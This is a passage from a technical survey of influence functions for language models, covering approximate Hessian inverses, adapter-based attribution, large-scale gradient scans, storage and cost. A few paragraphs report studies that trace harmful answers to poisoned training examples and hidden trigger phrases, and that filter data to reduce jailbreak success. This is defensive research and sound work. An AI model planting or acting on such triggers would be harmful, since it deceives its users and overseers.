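where vec(g) stacks the columns of g. The inverse of this Kronecker product requires inverting only the d × d matrix E[ggᵀ]. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, that matrix takes up 67 megabytes, compared with 4.3 gigabytes for the full block of one thin matrix.

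Zhou and colleagues argue that the columns have mean zero when training has converged, but convergence does not make them independent or equally large. Zhang and Amiri object that the assumption often fails. For d = 1 and r = 2, suppose the gradient is (3,1) or (−3,−1) with equal probability, so its mean is zero. The true curvature is 10 along (3,1) and zero perpendicular to it, but the one-sided formula gives 5 in both directions.

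The assumption also saves very little compared with K-FAC. U and V each act as an ordinary linear layer, so their gradients for a single token are outer products and K-FAC can be applied to them, although Kwon and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both describe EK-FAC as difficult to apply to LoRA. K-FAC would need one d × d factor and one r × r factor for each matrix. At rank 8, the r × r factor has just 64 entries, and HyperINF in effect replaces it with a multiple of the identity.

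### Schulz's iteration

HyperINF inverts its damped matrix A with Schulz's iteration, which starts from a guess X₀ and repeats

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ(2I − AXₜ).

Multiplying out shows that I − AXₜ₊₁ = (I − AXₜ)², so each step squares the error. The table shows the iteration for the number 4, whose inverse is 0.25, starting from 0.1.

| Step | Estimate | Error, 1 − 4x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.1600 | 0.36 |
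| 2 | 0.2176 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.2458 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.2499 | 0.0003 |

Starting from 0.6 instead gives an error of −1.4, which grows when squared. For matrices, Zhou and colleagues prove convergence if the norm of I − AX₀ is below 1. With X₀ = αI, α must therefore be less than 2 divided by A's largest eigenvalue, the same limit as for LiSSA's scale. Running t Schulz steps gives exactly the first 2ᵗ terms of LiSSA's series, so twenty steps give about a million terms. But each step multiplies whole matrices, so the method is practical only when A is small enough to store.

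Zhou and colleagues tested the solvers on random matrices with 512 to 4,096 rows, built from 200 to 12,800 samples. HyperINF reached a low error every time, while LiSSA often diverged and DataInf's error grew with the size of the matrix. But Zhou and colleagues started Schulz's iteration from α = 0.0005 and gave LiSSA a scale of 1. The largest eigenvalue of the hardest matrix is about 30, so LiSSA had to diverge on that matrix. With a scale of 0.0005, it would have converged, though very slowly.

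A more relevant competitor is PyTorch's built-in matrix inverse. Zhou and colleagues report that it took 0.07 seconds for a matrix with 4,096 rows and was slightly more accurate than Schulz's iteration. They report 0.001 seconds for 20 Schulz steps on the same size of matrix, which is less than their time for a matrix with 16 rows. Those 20 steps require about 5.5 × 10¹² arithmetic operations, more than ten times what their A100 GPU can do in a millisecond even at 16-bit precision. The timer probably stopped before the GPU had finished, so the claimed speed advantage is unreliable.

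### HyperINF against DataInf

Zhou and colleagues searched for flipped labels in six text-classification tasks, using RoBERTa-large with rank-16 adapters. The table gives the average percentage of the mislabelled examples that appeared in the highest-ranked 20% and 40% of the data. A random ranking would place 20% and 40% of them there, respectively.

| Method | Top 20% | Top 40% |
|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | 36.4 | 46.0 |
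| Gradient dot product | 49.5 | 57.7 |
| DataInf | 51.7 | 61.1 |
| HyperINF | 57.7 | 71.9 |

At rank 8, the one-sided matrix did about as well as the full block, so the improvement over DataInf probably comes from the more accurate inverse.

They also ran a small retraining test in which they split each training set into five groups by score, removed one group at a time, and retrained. They then compared how the groups ranked by change in loss with how they ranked by score. Averaged over the six tasks, the rank correlation was 0.57 for HyperINF and 0.02 for DataInf. With only five groups, each correlation is very noisy, but HyperINF's average is well above what chance would usually produce.

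The benefit for choosing training data was smaller. With rank-64 adapters on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, training on the 20% of examples that scored best under HyperINF gave an average accuracy of 48.1% on four reasoning tasks, compared with 47.1% for the best 20% under DataInf and 46.1% for a random 20%. Training on all the data gave 46.0%, but for only one epoch instead of five, so it is not a fair baseline.

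### Independent tests of DataInf

Zhang and Amiri included DataInf in the label-flipping experiment described in the previous section. DataInf beat gradient dot products on all four tasks at both adapter ranks, but keeping just 16 random gradient entries and inverting their curvature exactly did better still.

| Method | MRPC | QNLI | QQP | SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataInf, rank 2 | 0.789 | 0.753 | 0.723 | 0.934 |
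| 16 random entries, rank 2 | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.935 |
| DataInf, rank 8 | 0.794 | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| 16 random entries, rank 8 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.825 | 0.838 |

On QNLI at rank 8, DataInf took 13.4 seconds to compute the IHVPs, while compressed gradients took 4.8 seconds on average. DataInf's detection scores did not generally fall at the higher rank, so its success at finding bad labels does not track how closely it approximates the exact inverse.

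*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the sentence and arithmetic tests with LoRA on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example had the same class as the query. The last column gives results for a method that compares the model's internal representations of the two texts and uses no gradients.

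| Model and task | Dot product | DataInf | Representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, sentences | 14% | 39% | 100% |
| Llama 2, arithmetic | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral, sentences | 54% | 32% | 100% |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 94% | 96% | 100% |

DataInf's near-perfect result on sentences did not carry over, and its large advantage over dot products on arithmetic disappeared. On the sentence task with Mistral, it was clearly worse than the dot product. These figures show that DataInf's original results depend heavily on the setup. A later section covers the broader evidence that influence functions do poorly on language models.

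*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan et al., 2025) found little difference between DataInf and the dot product on two models of about a billion parameters each. In a search for toxic training examples, DataInf had an average precision of 0.563 on Pythia and 0.552 on Llama 3.2, compared with 0.522 and 0.550 for the dot product. Scaling the gradients to equal length, without any curvature, gave 0.584 and 0.686. A correction with a trace below 1 in each layer would keep DataInf close to the dot product if the gradients have many important directions.

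In *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions*, Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025) combined DataInf with textual similarity to choose worked examples for a language model's prompt. They selected candidates by similarity, then reordered them with DataInf scores from a small fine-tuned RoBERTa, and the combination improved accuracy. *Influcoder* (2026) instead skips the inverse Hessian and measures the cosine between adapter gradients, on the grounds that estimating the inverse can be unstable.

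### What the frozen weights leave out

To find which fine-tuning examples shaped a LoRA model, one needs only the adapter gradients, because retraining without an example could change the adapter but would leave the pretrained weights W₀ exactly as they were. Adapter gradients carry no information about changes to W₀, which holds most of the model's knowledge, but W₀ still affects the influence score because every gradient passes through it.

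The objection holds for questions about pretraining data. Removing a pretraining document would change W₀. Estimating that change requires the curvature of the full pretrained model, as in Bao and colleagues' two-stage formula, so the adapter's small size no longer helps.

When researchers use an adapter in place of full fine-tuning to save compute, its influence scores can miss examples that matter. At any moment, a rank-8 adapter can change a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in only 65,472 independent directions out of 16.8 million. An example whose full gradient is orthogonal to all of those directions gets a score of zero from that layer, even if it would have changed a fully fine-tuned model.

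*Donors and Recipients* (2025) provides a rough comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning from a small experiment on how training for one task or language affects others. The changes in performance under the two methods had a correlation of 0.83 and an average difference close to zero, but they agreed in direction only about 67% of the time. If single training examples behave similarly, an adapter may identify broad patterns correctly and still get the sign of many individual influences wrong.

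*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) converts fully fine-tuned models into adapters to compute influence scores with DataInf. For each layer, it keeps the four leading singular components of the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights. The scores describe the resulting rank-4 model and apply to the original only as far as the conversion preserves its behaviour. Comparing the two models' outputs before computing any influence would test this.

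## Running the computation on models with tens of billions of parameters

Adapters keep the number of trained parameters small, but questions about pretraining data involve the whole model. With EK-FAC, the IHVP is a small part of the computation at this scale. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 32,768 outputs, applying the fitted inverse to one query gradient takes about as much arithmetic as computing the layer's gradient for 53 sequences of 512 tokens. The program must compare the result with the gradient of every training sequence it scores, and a corpus of a trillion tokens contains about two billion sequences of that length.

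A program can recompute the training gradients for each new set of queries, or compute them once and store them. Recomputing avoids compressing the gradients but repeats the step that takes the most compute. Storing them makes later queries fast, but they fit on disk only after heavy compression.

### Why a full scan costs as much as pretraining

Computing a sequence's gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, just as training on it does, or about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If a model sees its pretraining text once, computing gradients for the whole corpus therefore takes about as much computation as pretraining did.

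Grosse and colleagues point out that loading uncompressed gradients from disk is slower than recomputing them, so saving them would not help. For their 52-billion-parameter model, computing the gradient of one 512-token sequence takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 0.4 seconds on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. If the MLP layers hold two thirds of the parameters, their gradient takes up 139 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A disk that reads 3 gigabytes per second would need 46 seconds to load it.

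### Filtering the candidates with TF-IDF

One way to avoid a full scan is to compute gradients only for sequences that share words with the query. Grosse and colleagues chose these candidates with a variant of TF-IDF that ignores how often a token appears in a sequence. Each query token that a sequence contains adds

log[(C + 1)/(n + 0.5)]

to the sequence's score, where C is the number of sequences in the corpus and n is the number that contain the token. In a corpus of 10 million sequences, a token that appears in 100 of them adds 11.5, while one that appears in 9 million adds 0.1.

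They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query and computed influence only for those. At the speed assumed above, this takes about one GPU-hour per query on the 52-billion-parameter model.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the filter significantly biases the results. If two queries have different influential sequences, the model may have learned the answers from different text, or the filter may have selected different candidates. The filter also removes sequences that are related to the query in meaning but share few words with it. Such sequences were among the most interesting results for the largest model, whose influential sequences tended to be more abstractly related to the query than those of smaller models.

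### Sharing one scan among many queries

Query batching removes the bias introduced by filtering the training text, because it scans unfiltered text for many queries at once. A training gradient does not depend on the query, so a program can compute it once, take its dot product with the IHVP of every query, and then discard it. Holding all the IHVPs in memory is difficult, since each is as large as a full gradient.

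Grosse and colleagues solve this by storing a rank-32 approximation of each layer's IHVP, which is a sum of 32 outer products uwᵀ, where u has one entry per output and w has one per input. For the layer with 8,192 inputs and 32,768 outputs, this reduces 268 million numbers to 1.3 million, a factor of 205. If every layer compressed equally well, a query's 139 gigabytes would shrink to about 0.7. They report that hundreds of queries fit in memory.

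A query gradient has low rank because each token contributes one outer product to it, so a 40-token query gives a rank of at most 40. Applying EK-FAC's inverse removes this limit because it divides different entries of the rotated gradient by different numbers. But on the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found that rank-32 approximations barely changed the final scores.

The low-rank form can also save arithmetic. The dot product of uwᵀ with a training gradient is Σₜ (u·sₜ)(w·aₜ), where aₜ and sₜ are the layer's activations and output gradients at token t. A program can calculate this without forming the training gradient. For a 512-token sequence, this takes about 0.7 billion multiplications per query in this layer, whereas forming the gradient takes 137 billion. Forming the gradient is worthwhile only with more than about 340 queries.

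Scanning 10 million sequences requires 1,000 times as many gradients as scoring 10,000 filtered candidates, so batching takes less computation per query than filtering only when more than 1,000 queries share the scan. With 100 queries, batching takes about ten times as much computation per query, but its results do not depend on shared words.

### Choosing the size of the 52-billion-parameter scan

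Even with batching, Grosse and colleagues could scan only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. To decide how much was enough, they compared random scanning with the TF-IDF filter:

1. They computed influence scores for 5 million unfiltered sequences and fitted a power law to the highest 0.01% of the scores for each query.
2. They found the ten highest scores among the sequences that TF-IDF had selected for the same query.
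3. They used the power law to estimate how many unfiltered sequences they would have to scan to find ten with scores at least that high.

About 5 million sequences were enough for most queries, so they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or 5.1 billion tokens, in their other experiments. Computing the gradients for 5.1 billion tokens on the 52-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above. They fitted the EK-FAC factors once per model, for the MLP weights only, and reused them for every query.

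A scan of this size matches the filter but does not find the most influential sequences in the corpus. For three queries, the fitted power law had infinite variance, which means a tail so heavy that doubling the number of sequences scanned would raise the typical tenth-highest score by more than 40%. Grosse and colleagues accept that they probably missed sequences more influential than those they found.

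Some of the top results also looked irrelevant to the query. In many of these, almost all the influence came from a few tokens. Grosse and colleagues marked such sequences as spurious and usually left them out of the examples they showed, but they could not tell whether the scores reflected errors in the algorithm or real effects.

### Scans with 7 and 35 billion parameters

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same approach in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to study whether two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, solve simple maths problems by retrieving answers or by applying procedures learned from many documents. They found evidence for the latter.

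"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" went through the pretraining data in its original order and sampled six documents at random from each batch. This gave 5 million documents of 512 tokens, or about 2.5 billion tokens, spread over the whole of training. The paper scored all of them against 100 queries per model in a single pass.

They fitted EK-FAC to 100,000 documents with a damping factor of 0.1. To save memory, they split the factors into two blocks for the smaller model and four for the larger. The curvature data still came to about 70 billion and 320 billion numbers, nine or ten times the models' parameter counts. At four bytes each, the larger set takes up 1.3 terabytes. The document gradients still took more computation than the curvature, because fitting EK-FAC requires only two passes over 100,000 documents, or 4% as many gradients as the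 scan.

Ruis and colleagues measured how much these shortcuts changed influence scores for GPT-2, which is small enough that the scores can also be computed without them. They compared scores for 4,656 training sequences and 32 queries.

| Shortcuts used | Correlation with full EK-FAC |
|---|---|
| Low-rank query gradients | 0.96 |
| Low-rank query gradients, two blocks | 0.95 |
| Low-rank query gradients, four blocks | 0.93 |

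More than half of the loss came from compressing the query gradients. The correlations were computed over all the training sequences, so agreement on the few highest-ranked ones could be lower.

They also checked whether the scores identify data that affects accuracy. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 of them and fine-tuned it again. Accuracy was 57% after removing random examples, 43% after removing those with the highest gradient dot products, and 38% after removing those with the highest EK-FAC influence. EK-FAC's advantage over dot products was smaller or absent when they removed fewer examples. The test covers only fine-tuning data because repeating pretraining would have taken far too much compute.

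In the main experiment, the query gradients came from the fine-tuned models, which follow instructions better, while the document gradients and curvature came from the base models. Ruis and colleagues therefore had to treat the curvature of fine-tuning as the identity matrix. In effect, they assumed that all changes from pretraining survive fine-tuning equally well. Under the two-stage formula for pretraining and fine-tuning, changes survive less well in directions where the fine-tuning loss has high curvature.

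### Storing training gradients with LoRIF

A company that audits its models regularly would have to repeat these scans for every new set of questions. Storing compressed gradients, as LoGra does, avoids this, but reading them back takes most of the time. In Li and colleagues' test on GPT-2 with 233,000 training sequences, LoGra took 211 seconds to score 1,000 queries, and loading 617 gigabytes of compressed gradients took 96% of that time.

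Loading takes most of the time because the GPU does little arithmetic on each number it receives. The disk supplied about 1.5 billion numbers per second, and for each query the GPU performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per number. For 1,000 queries, this is about 3 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of what the H200 GPU in the test can do.

LoRIF reduces the loading time by storing each layer's compressed gradient as two thin matrices whose product approximates it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRIF with compressed gradients of 32 × 32 entries per layer. At rank 1, LoRIF approximates each of these gradients as uvᵀ, where u and v have 32 entries each, so it stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The dot product of two such gradients is (u·u′)(v·v′), which can be computed without rebuilding the matrices. At rank c, storage for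 a d₁ × d₂ matrix falls from d₁d₂ numbers to c(d₁ + d₂).

In the GPT-2 test, rank-1 storage cut the query time from 211 to 11 seconds. Simplifying the curvature matrix then reduced it to 7 seconds.

A rank-1 approximation keeps only 30% of the squared length of the compressed gradient in GPT-2's MLP layers and 38% in its attention layers. Li and colleagues compensate by compressing less in the random projection. Doubling both d₁ and d₂ quadruples the number of entries in the matrix but only doubles the storage at rank 1. They found that, for a given amount of disk space, a larger projection improved the LDS more than a higher rank did.

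The table compares stored and recomputed gradients on GPT-2, for a batch of 487 queries on one H200.

| Method | Setup | Time per batch | Storage | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | 7 hours | 20 hours | 2.3 gigabytes | 0.394 |
| LoGra | 37 minutes | 211 seconds | 617 gigabytes | 0.312 |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 6 hours | 287 seconds | 549 gigabytes | 0.343 |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 48 minutes | 26 seconds | 18 gigabytes | 0.207 |

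Recomputing gave the best scores, and rank-1 storage was much less accurate. But recomputation probably needs less time than the 20 hours EK-FAC took. LoGra computed and compressed gradients for the same sequences in under 24 minutes, so one pass of gradient computation can't account for most of the 20 hours. A better implementation of query batching might narrow the gap considerably.

### The 70-billion-parameter run

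Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to Apertus-70B, an open language model, and the 3.8 million examples used to fine-tune it. They cut each example to 512 tokens and split each layer's computation between two H200 GPUs. The queries were 1,000 prompts with the model's own responses.

The largest layer has 43,008 × 8,192 weights. LoGra compressed each side 512-fold, which leaves 84 × 16 = 1,344 numbers. LoRIF compressed each side only 64-fold, to 672 × 128, and then stored a rank-1 approximation, which takes 672 + 128 = 800 numbers. LoRIF therefore used less disk space, even though its matrix had 64 times as many entries as LoGra's before the rank-1 step.

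A full curvature matrix for this layer would take up 30 gigabytes. LoRIF keeps only its 512 leading directions, which take up 176 megabytes. It finds them by rebuilding the compressed gradients in batches from the stored factors.

| Method | Compression per side | Setup | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 512-fold | 180 hours | 1,949 gigabytes | 1,088 seconds | 0.18% |
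| LoRIF | 256-fold | 186 hours | 358 gigabytes | 223 seconds | 0.26% |
| LoRIF | 64-fold | 200 hours | 1,433 gigabytes | 844 seconds | 0.39% |

Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score instead of the LDS, because computing the LDS would require retraining the model many times. For each query, they trained the model for one step on the 48 highest-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the response rose. On GPT-2, gradient-based methods with a higher LDS also tended to have a higher tail-patch score.

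Still, the score is a weak test of the inverse. A small step of plain gradient descent raises the log-probability in proportion to the dot product of the query gradient with the average gradient of the chosen examples, so the test directly rewards gradient similarity. Using curvature still raised the score from 0.41% to 0.55% on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, with the same projection.

Li and colleagues also used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge how relevant each method's top-ranked example was to the query. On Apertus, it rated LoRIF's example more relevant for 41% of the queries, LoGra's for 9%, and the two as tied for the rest. Relevance is only a rough sign of influence, though.

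LoRIF's faster queries save little computation overall, because computing the gradients takes 180 hours or more with either method. With 64-fold compression, LoRIF's total running time falls below LoGra's only after 295,000 queries. Its main benefits are better scores, less storage and a shorter wait for each batch.

Reddy and colleagues reduced LoRIF's setup time by dropping the curvature correction and using gradients from only the last four transformer blocks, so the backward pass could stop early. With eight H100 GPUs, they processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour. The inverse can change the order of the scores as well as their size, so they are wrong to argue that they don't need the correction just because they use the scores only to rank examples for removal. Removing the 20% of examples most similar to unsafe responses reduced the success rate of one type of jailbreak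 attack by up to 22%. This is evidence that gradient similarity is useful for safety filtering, but it doesn't show that gradient similarity estimates influence accurately.

### Software

Kronfluence is the public implementation of EK-FAC influence. Its project page, *Influence Functions with (Eigenvalue-corrected) Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, describes a two-stage workflow. After the user supplies a trained model, the datasets and a definition of the loss, one call fits the factors and saves them under a name. A second call uses those factors to compute the influence of every training example on every query.

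Ruis and colleagues wrote their own code based on Kronfluence, because in 2024 the library did not work for models above about 1 billion parameters. On GPT-2, the two programs' scores had a correlation of 0.993, and their top 50 documents had 47 in common on average.

Kronfluence can be slow even on small models. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), it took about 16 hours per query to score 100,000 documents of up to 300 tokens, using the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on one V100, an older GPU. It computed a separate score for each token. At this rate, scoring 5 million documents would take about 33 days per query.

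In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used about 190 hours of L40S GPU time on five models with only 67 million parameters each. They scored 2.4 million sentences for their effect on 15 grammatical phenomena. They also divided each score by a measure of the sentence's self-influence, which requires applying the approximate inverse Hessian to every training gradient as well as to the queries.

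Bergson lets users choose among curvature matrices including K-FAC, EK-FAC and the plain second moment of the gradients (*Influence Functions & Preconditioners*). *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that chooses between two exact ways of representing a layer's gradient. It can form the full matrix, or keep each token's activations and output gradients and compute dot products from those. Keeping the token vectors takes less arithmetic for short sequences and wide layers, while forming the matrix is better for long sequences and large batches of comparisons. The library estimates the arithmetic for each layer and picks the option that needs less.

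Liu and colleagues report that their library was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative. They ran K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters, but they first compressed each side of a layer to 64 numbers, so the curvature factors were only 64 × 64. This is much closer to LoGra than to the EK-FAC of the 52-billion-parameter run, which used full-size gradients. They also scored only 512 training sequences in each test, so the results show that the computation fits in memory, but not how much compute a large scan would take.

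### Sharding and numerical precision

At two bytes per parameter, a 110-billion-parameter model takes up 220 gigabytes, more than the 141 gigabytes an H200 can hold. Liu and colleagues therefore sharded their largest model, splitting its parameters among four H200s. Some attribution software, including LogIX, the library that implements LoGra, only supports copying the whole model to every GPU, so it only works with models that fit on one GPU.

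The curvature data for the 35-billion-parameter Command R model takes up 1.3 terabytes, enough to fill nine H200 GPUs. Since EK-FAC treats layers separately, a program can store different layers on different GPUs or load a few at a time. Including interactions between layers would make this much harder.

Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory. Liu and colleagues ran their speed tests in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds each number with an error of up to 0.4%. This matters little for a dot product, where errors in many entries partly cancel. Rounding a curvature matrix is riskier, because it can shift small eigenvalues by an amount proportional to the largest. In the three-direction example from the first section, an error of 0.4% of the largest eigenvalue is 0.4, or 40 times the smallest. Computing eigenvectors and eigenvalues in 32-bit precision is therefore safer,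 even if the model runs in 16-bit.

Tests against retraining also need high precision. To measure the effect of removing a single sequence, Liu and colleagues switched to 32-bit arithmetic and turned off dropout, because the changes in loss were very small.

### Parameters that the calculations leave out

Ruis and colleagues, like Grosse and colleagues, computed influence only for the MLP weights. Liu and colleagues included the attention layers but left out the embeddings and the output layer that converts the final activations into token scores. Kronfluence supports linear and convolutional layers, but not embedding or normalisation layers.

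The output layer is a particular problem for K-FAC and EK-FAC because it has one output for every token in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, the factor S would have 10 billion entries and take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Restricting the calculation to a few layers saves more but risks a larger error. Grosse and colleagues found that, on average, influence was spread about evenly across the layers. Layers near the input and output responded more to specific words, and middle layers responded more to abstract similarities. Using only the last four blocks, as Reddy and colleagues do, could therefore miss sequences related to a query mainly by theme.

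### Costs by model

The table lists the runs described above. The arithmetic column gives the estimated work for one pass of gradients, at six operations per parameter per token. The estimates for OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Apertus are based on every example having the maximum length.

| Model | Training text scored | Arithmetic | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradients recomputed** | | | | |
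| Five models, 67 million each | 2.4 million sentences | – | L40S | 190 GPU-hours |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 233,000 sequences | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 1 H200 | 7 hours, then 20 hours for 487 queries |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 100,000 documents | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 V100 | 16 hours per query |
| Command R, 7 billion | 5 million documents | 1 × 10²⁰ | – | – |
| Command R, 35 billion | 5 million documents | 5 × 10²⁰ | – | – |
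| Grosse and colleagues' largest, 52 billion | at least 10 million sequences | 2 × 10²¹ | – | – |
| **Gradients stored with LoRIF** | | | | |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 2.2 million examples | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 1 H200 | 68 to 72 hours, then 36 to 470 seconds for 1,000 queries |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 3.8 million examples | 8 × 10²⁰ | 2 H200s | 186 to 200 hours, then 223 to 844 seconds for 1,000 queries |

None of the large runs comes close to covering a pretraining corpus. The Apertus examples contain at most 1.9 billion tokens, and LoGra's gradient pass over them took 360 GPU-hours. At the same speed, a trillion tokens would take at least 185,000 GPU-hours. The gradients stored for those tokens would occupy more than 700 terabytes with LoRIF's more accurate setting. Li and colleagues leave attribution at that scale to future work.

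## How much accuracy each approximation costs

Nobody can compute the exact inverse Hessian for a large model, so researchers can't directly measure how much accuracy EK-FAC or compressed gradients lose. Hong and colleagues measured the accuracy lost at each step from the Hessian to K-FAC, using networks small enough that they could invert the full Hessian. For language models, researchers have to judge influence scores in other ways, and a method that does well on one test often does badly on another.

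### From the Hessian to K-FAC in four steps

Hong and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons with roughly 1,200 to 9,600 parameters on 1,617 of the 1,797 images in a set of 8 × 8-pixel handwritten digits. The networks use tanh, a smooth activation function, so dropping the residual R changes the curvature within each layer as well as between layers.

For each network, they computed influence scores with five matrices:

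1. The exact Hessian.
2. The Gauss-Newton matrix, which drops the residual.
3. The block Gauss-Newton matrix, which also drops the interactions between layers.
4. EK-FAC, which also replaces each block's eigenvectors with K-FAC's.
5. K-FAC, which also replaces the measured eigenvalues with products of the factors' eigenvalues.

They compared the scores with retraining on 100 random halves of the data, using 50 seeds for each half. This took 5,000 training runs per setting. They also measured how well each approximate inverse Ĥ⁻¹ undoes the exact Hessian. For training gradients v, the matrix error is the average of

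‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖² / ‖v‖².

Matrices with lower error generally had a higher LDS, and the five matrices ranked in the order listed above on both measures. The exact Hessian did at least about as well as the Gauss-Newton matrix, even though it can have negative eigenvalues and some networks had trained for only 10 epochs (passes over the data). The influence formula assumes that the network has reached a minimum, which those networks had not, so theory alone could not show whether a better Hessian would help.

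The first number in each cell of the table is the step's share of the total increase in matrix error, and the second is its share of the total loss of LDS, both in percent.

| Hidden layers × units | Epochs | Hessian to Gauss-Newton | Gauss-Newton to blocks | Blocks to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 16 | 10 | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| 8 × 16 | 100 | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
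| 8 × 16 | 1,000 | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| 4 × 16 | 100 | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
| 1 × 16 | 100 | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |
| 1 × 32 | 100 | 1 / 12 | 20 / 47 | 9 / 10 | 70 / 31 |
| 1 × 64 | 100 | 4 / 19 | 22 / 25 | 39 / 21 | 35 / 35 |
| 1 × 128 | 100 | 9 / 14 | 20 / 43 | 26 / 10 | 45 / 32 |

The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for 41 to 65% of the matrix error in the networks with 16 units per layer. It has the largest share of the error in six of the eight settings, and Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's eigenvalues cause most of the error. Their figures do not support their similar conclusion about the influence loss, because this step has the largest share of the LDS loss in only two settings and its share never exceeds 46%.

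After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix causes only 4% of the matrix error but 72% of the drop in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, this replacement causes 5% of the drop, because the residual shrinks as the network fits its training data. Ignoring interactions between layers then causes the largest share, 47%. ASTRA's gains over EK-FAC are consistent with this, since ASTRA's iterations restore those interactions.

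Every approximation was less accurate in deeper networks. The residual was a larger part of the Hessian, the links between layers were a larger part of the Gauss-Newton matrix, and K-FAC's eigenvectors, which EK-FAC also uses, overlapped less with the true leading eigenvectors.

Each percentage is a share of the total loss in LDS, which varies between settings. After 1,000 epochs the five matrices gave similar LDS values, so 47% of the loss may be a small amount. Hong and colleagues describe the 72% as percentage points of LDS, but the four figures in each setting add up to 100, as shares would. They also print losses as negative for some networks and positive for others. The table above shows all losses as positive, so the −2 means that EK-FAC did slightly better than the block matrix.

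The shares are noisy too. Widening a single hidden layer from 16 to 32 units raises the share of LDS loss due to ignoring interactions between layers from 9% to 47%, and such a small change doesn't explain the jump. Taking the steps in a different order could also change the shares.

### Why a small matrix error can cost more

Approximations with the same matrix error can change the influence score by different amounts. In the three-direction example, the damped eigenvalues are 100.1, 1.1 and 0.11, and both gradients equal (1,1,1). If an approximation halves the curvature in any one direction, the matrix error is 1/3. The magnitude of the score rises from 10.01 to 10.02 if that direction is the steepest, and to 19.10 if it is the flattest.

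The error measure is also far larger when curvature is underestimated than when it is overestimated by the same factor. In a single direction, estimating the curvature at a tenth of its true value gives an error of 81, while estimating it at ten times the true value gives 0.81. A few directions with badly underestimated curvature can therefore dominate the average. Their effect on the LDS depends on whether they matter for the queries.

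The method Hong and colleagues used to invert the matrices may also have affected the results. They used truncation instead of damping, because damping would have hidden some of the differences between the matrices. They dropped every eigenvalue with a magnitude below 0.0001 and inverted the rest exactly. An eigenvalue of 0.00011 then multiplies a gradient's component by about 9,100, while one of 0.00009 multiplies it by zero. With damping of 0.0001, the multipliers would be about 4,800 and 5,300. A small error in an eigenvalue near the threshold can therefore have a large effect under truncation but has almost none under damping. Most influence calculations use damping, so the five matrices may differ less in practice, though Hong and colleagues did not test this.

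### Poor results on fine-tuned language models

The sentence and arithmetic results for Llama 2 and Mistral in the section on adapters came from *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, in which Li and colleagues found that influence functions did poorly on most tasks. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful training examples with varying amounts of harmless data and tested whether a harmful answer could be traced back to the harmful examples. The table shows how often the top-ranked example for Llama 2 was harmful. The last column again gives results from comparing internal representations instead of gradients.

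| Harmful share of the data | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

Because 8% of the data was harmful, a random choice would be right 8% of the time. DataInf did no better than that, and the other two gradient methods did much worse. Comparing representations almost always ranked a harmful example first, but only about half of its top 20 were harmful, and on Mistral 16% were.

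A second task used hidden trigger phrases that made the model give harmful answers. DataInf's top-ranked example for Llama 2 contained the same trigger as the query 73% of the time when there was one trigger, but only 26% of the time when there were five. Comparing representations instead gave a match 100% of the time in both cases.

The first of three reasons Li and colleagues give for the failures is error in the IHVP. They argue that an adapter's Hessian has low rank, so its damped inverse is close to I/λ, with an error of about ‖H‖/λ². But this estimate holds only where the curvature is well below the damping. With an eigenvalue of 100 and damping of 0.1, it gives an error of 10,000, while the true error is 9.99, nearly as large as 1/λ, which is 10. The inverse still matters when the Hessian has low rank, because training gradients lie mostly in the few directions that have curvature.

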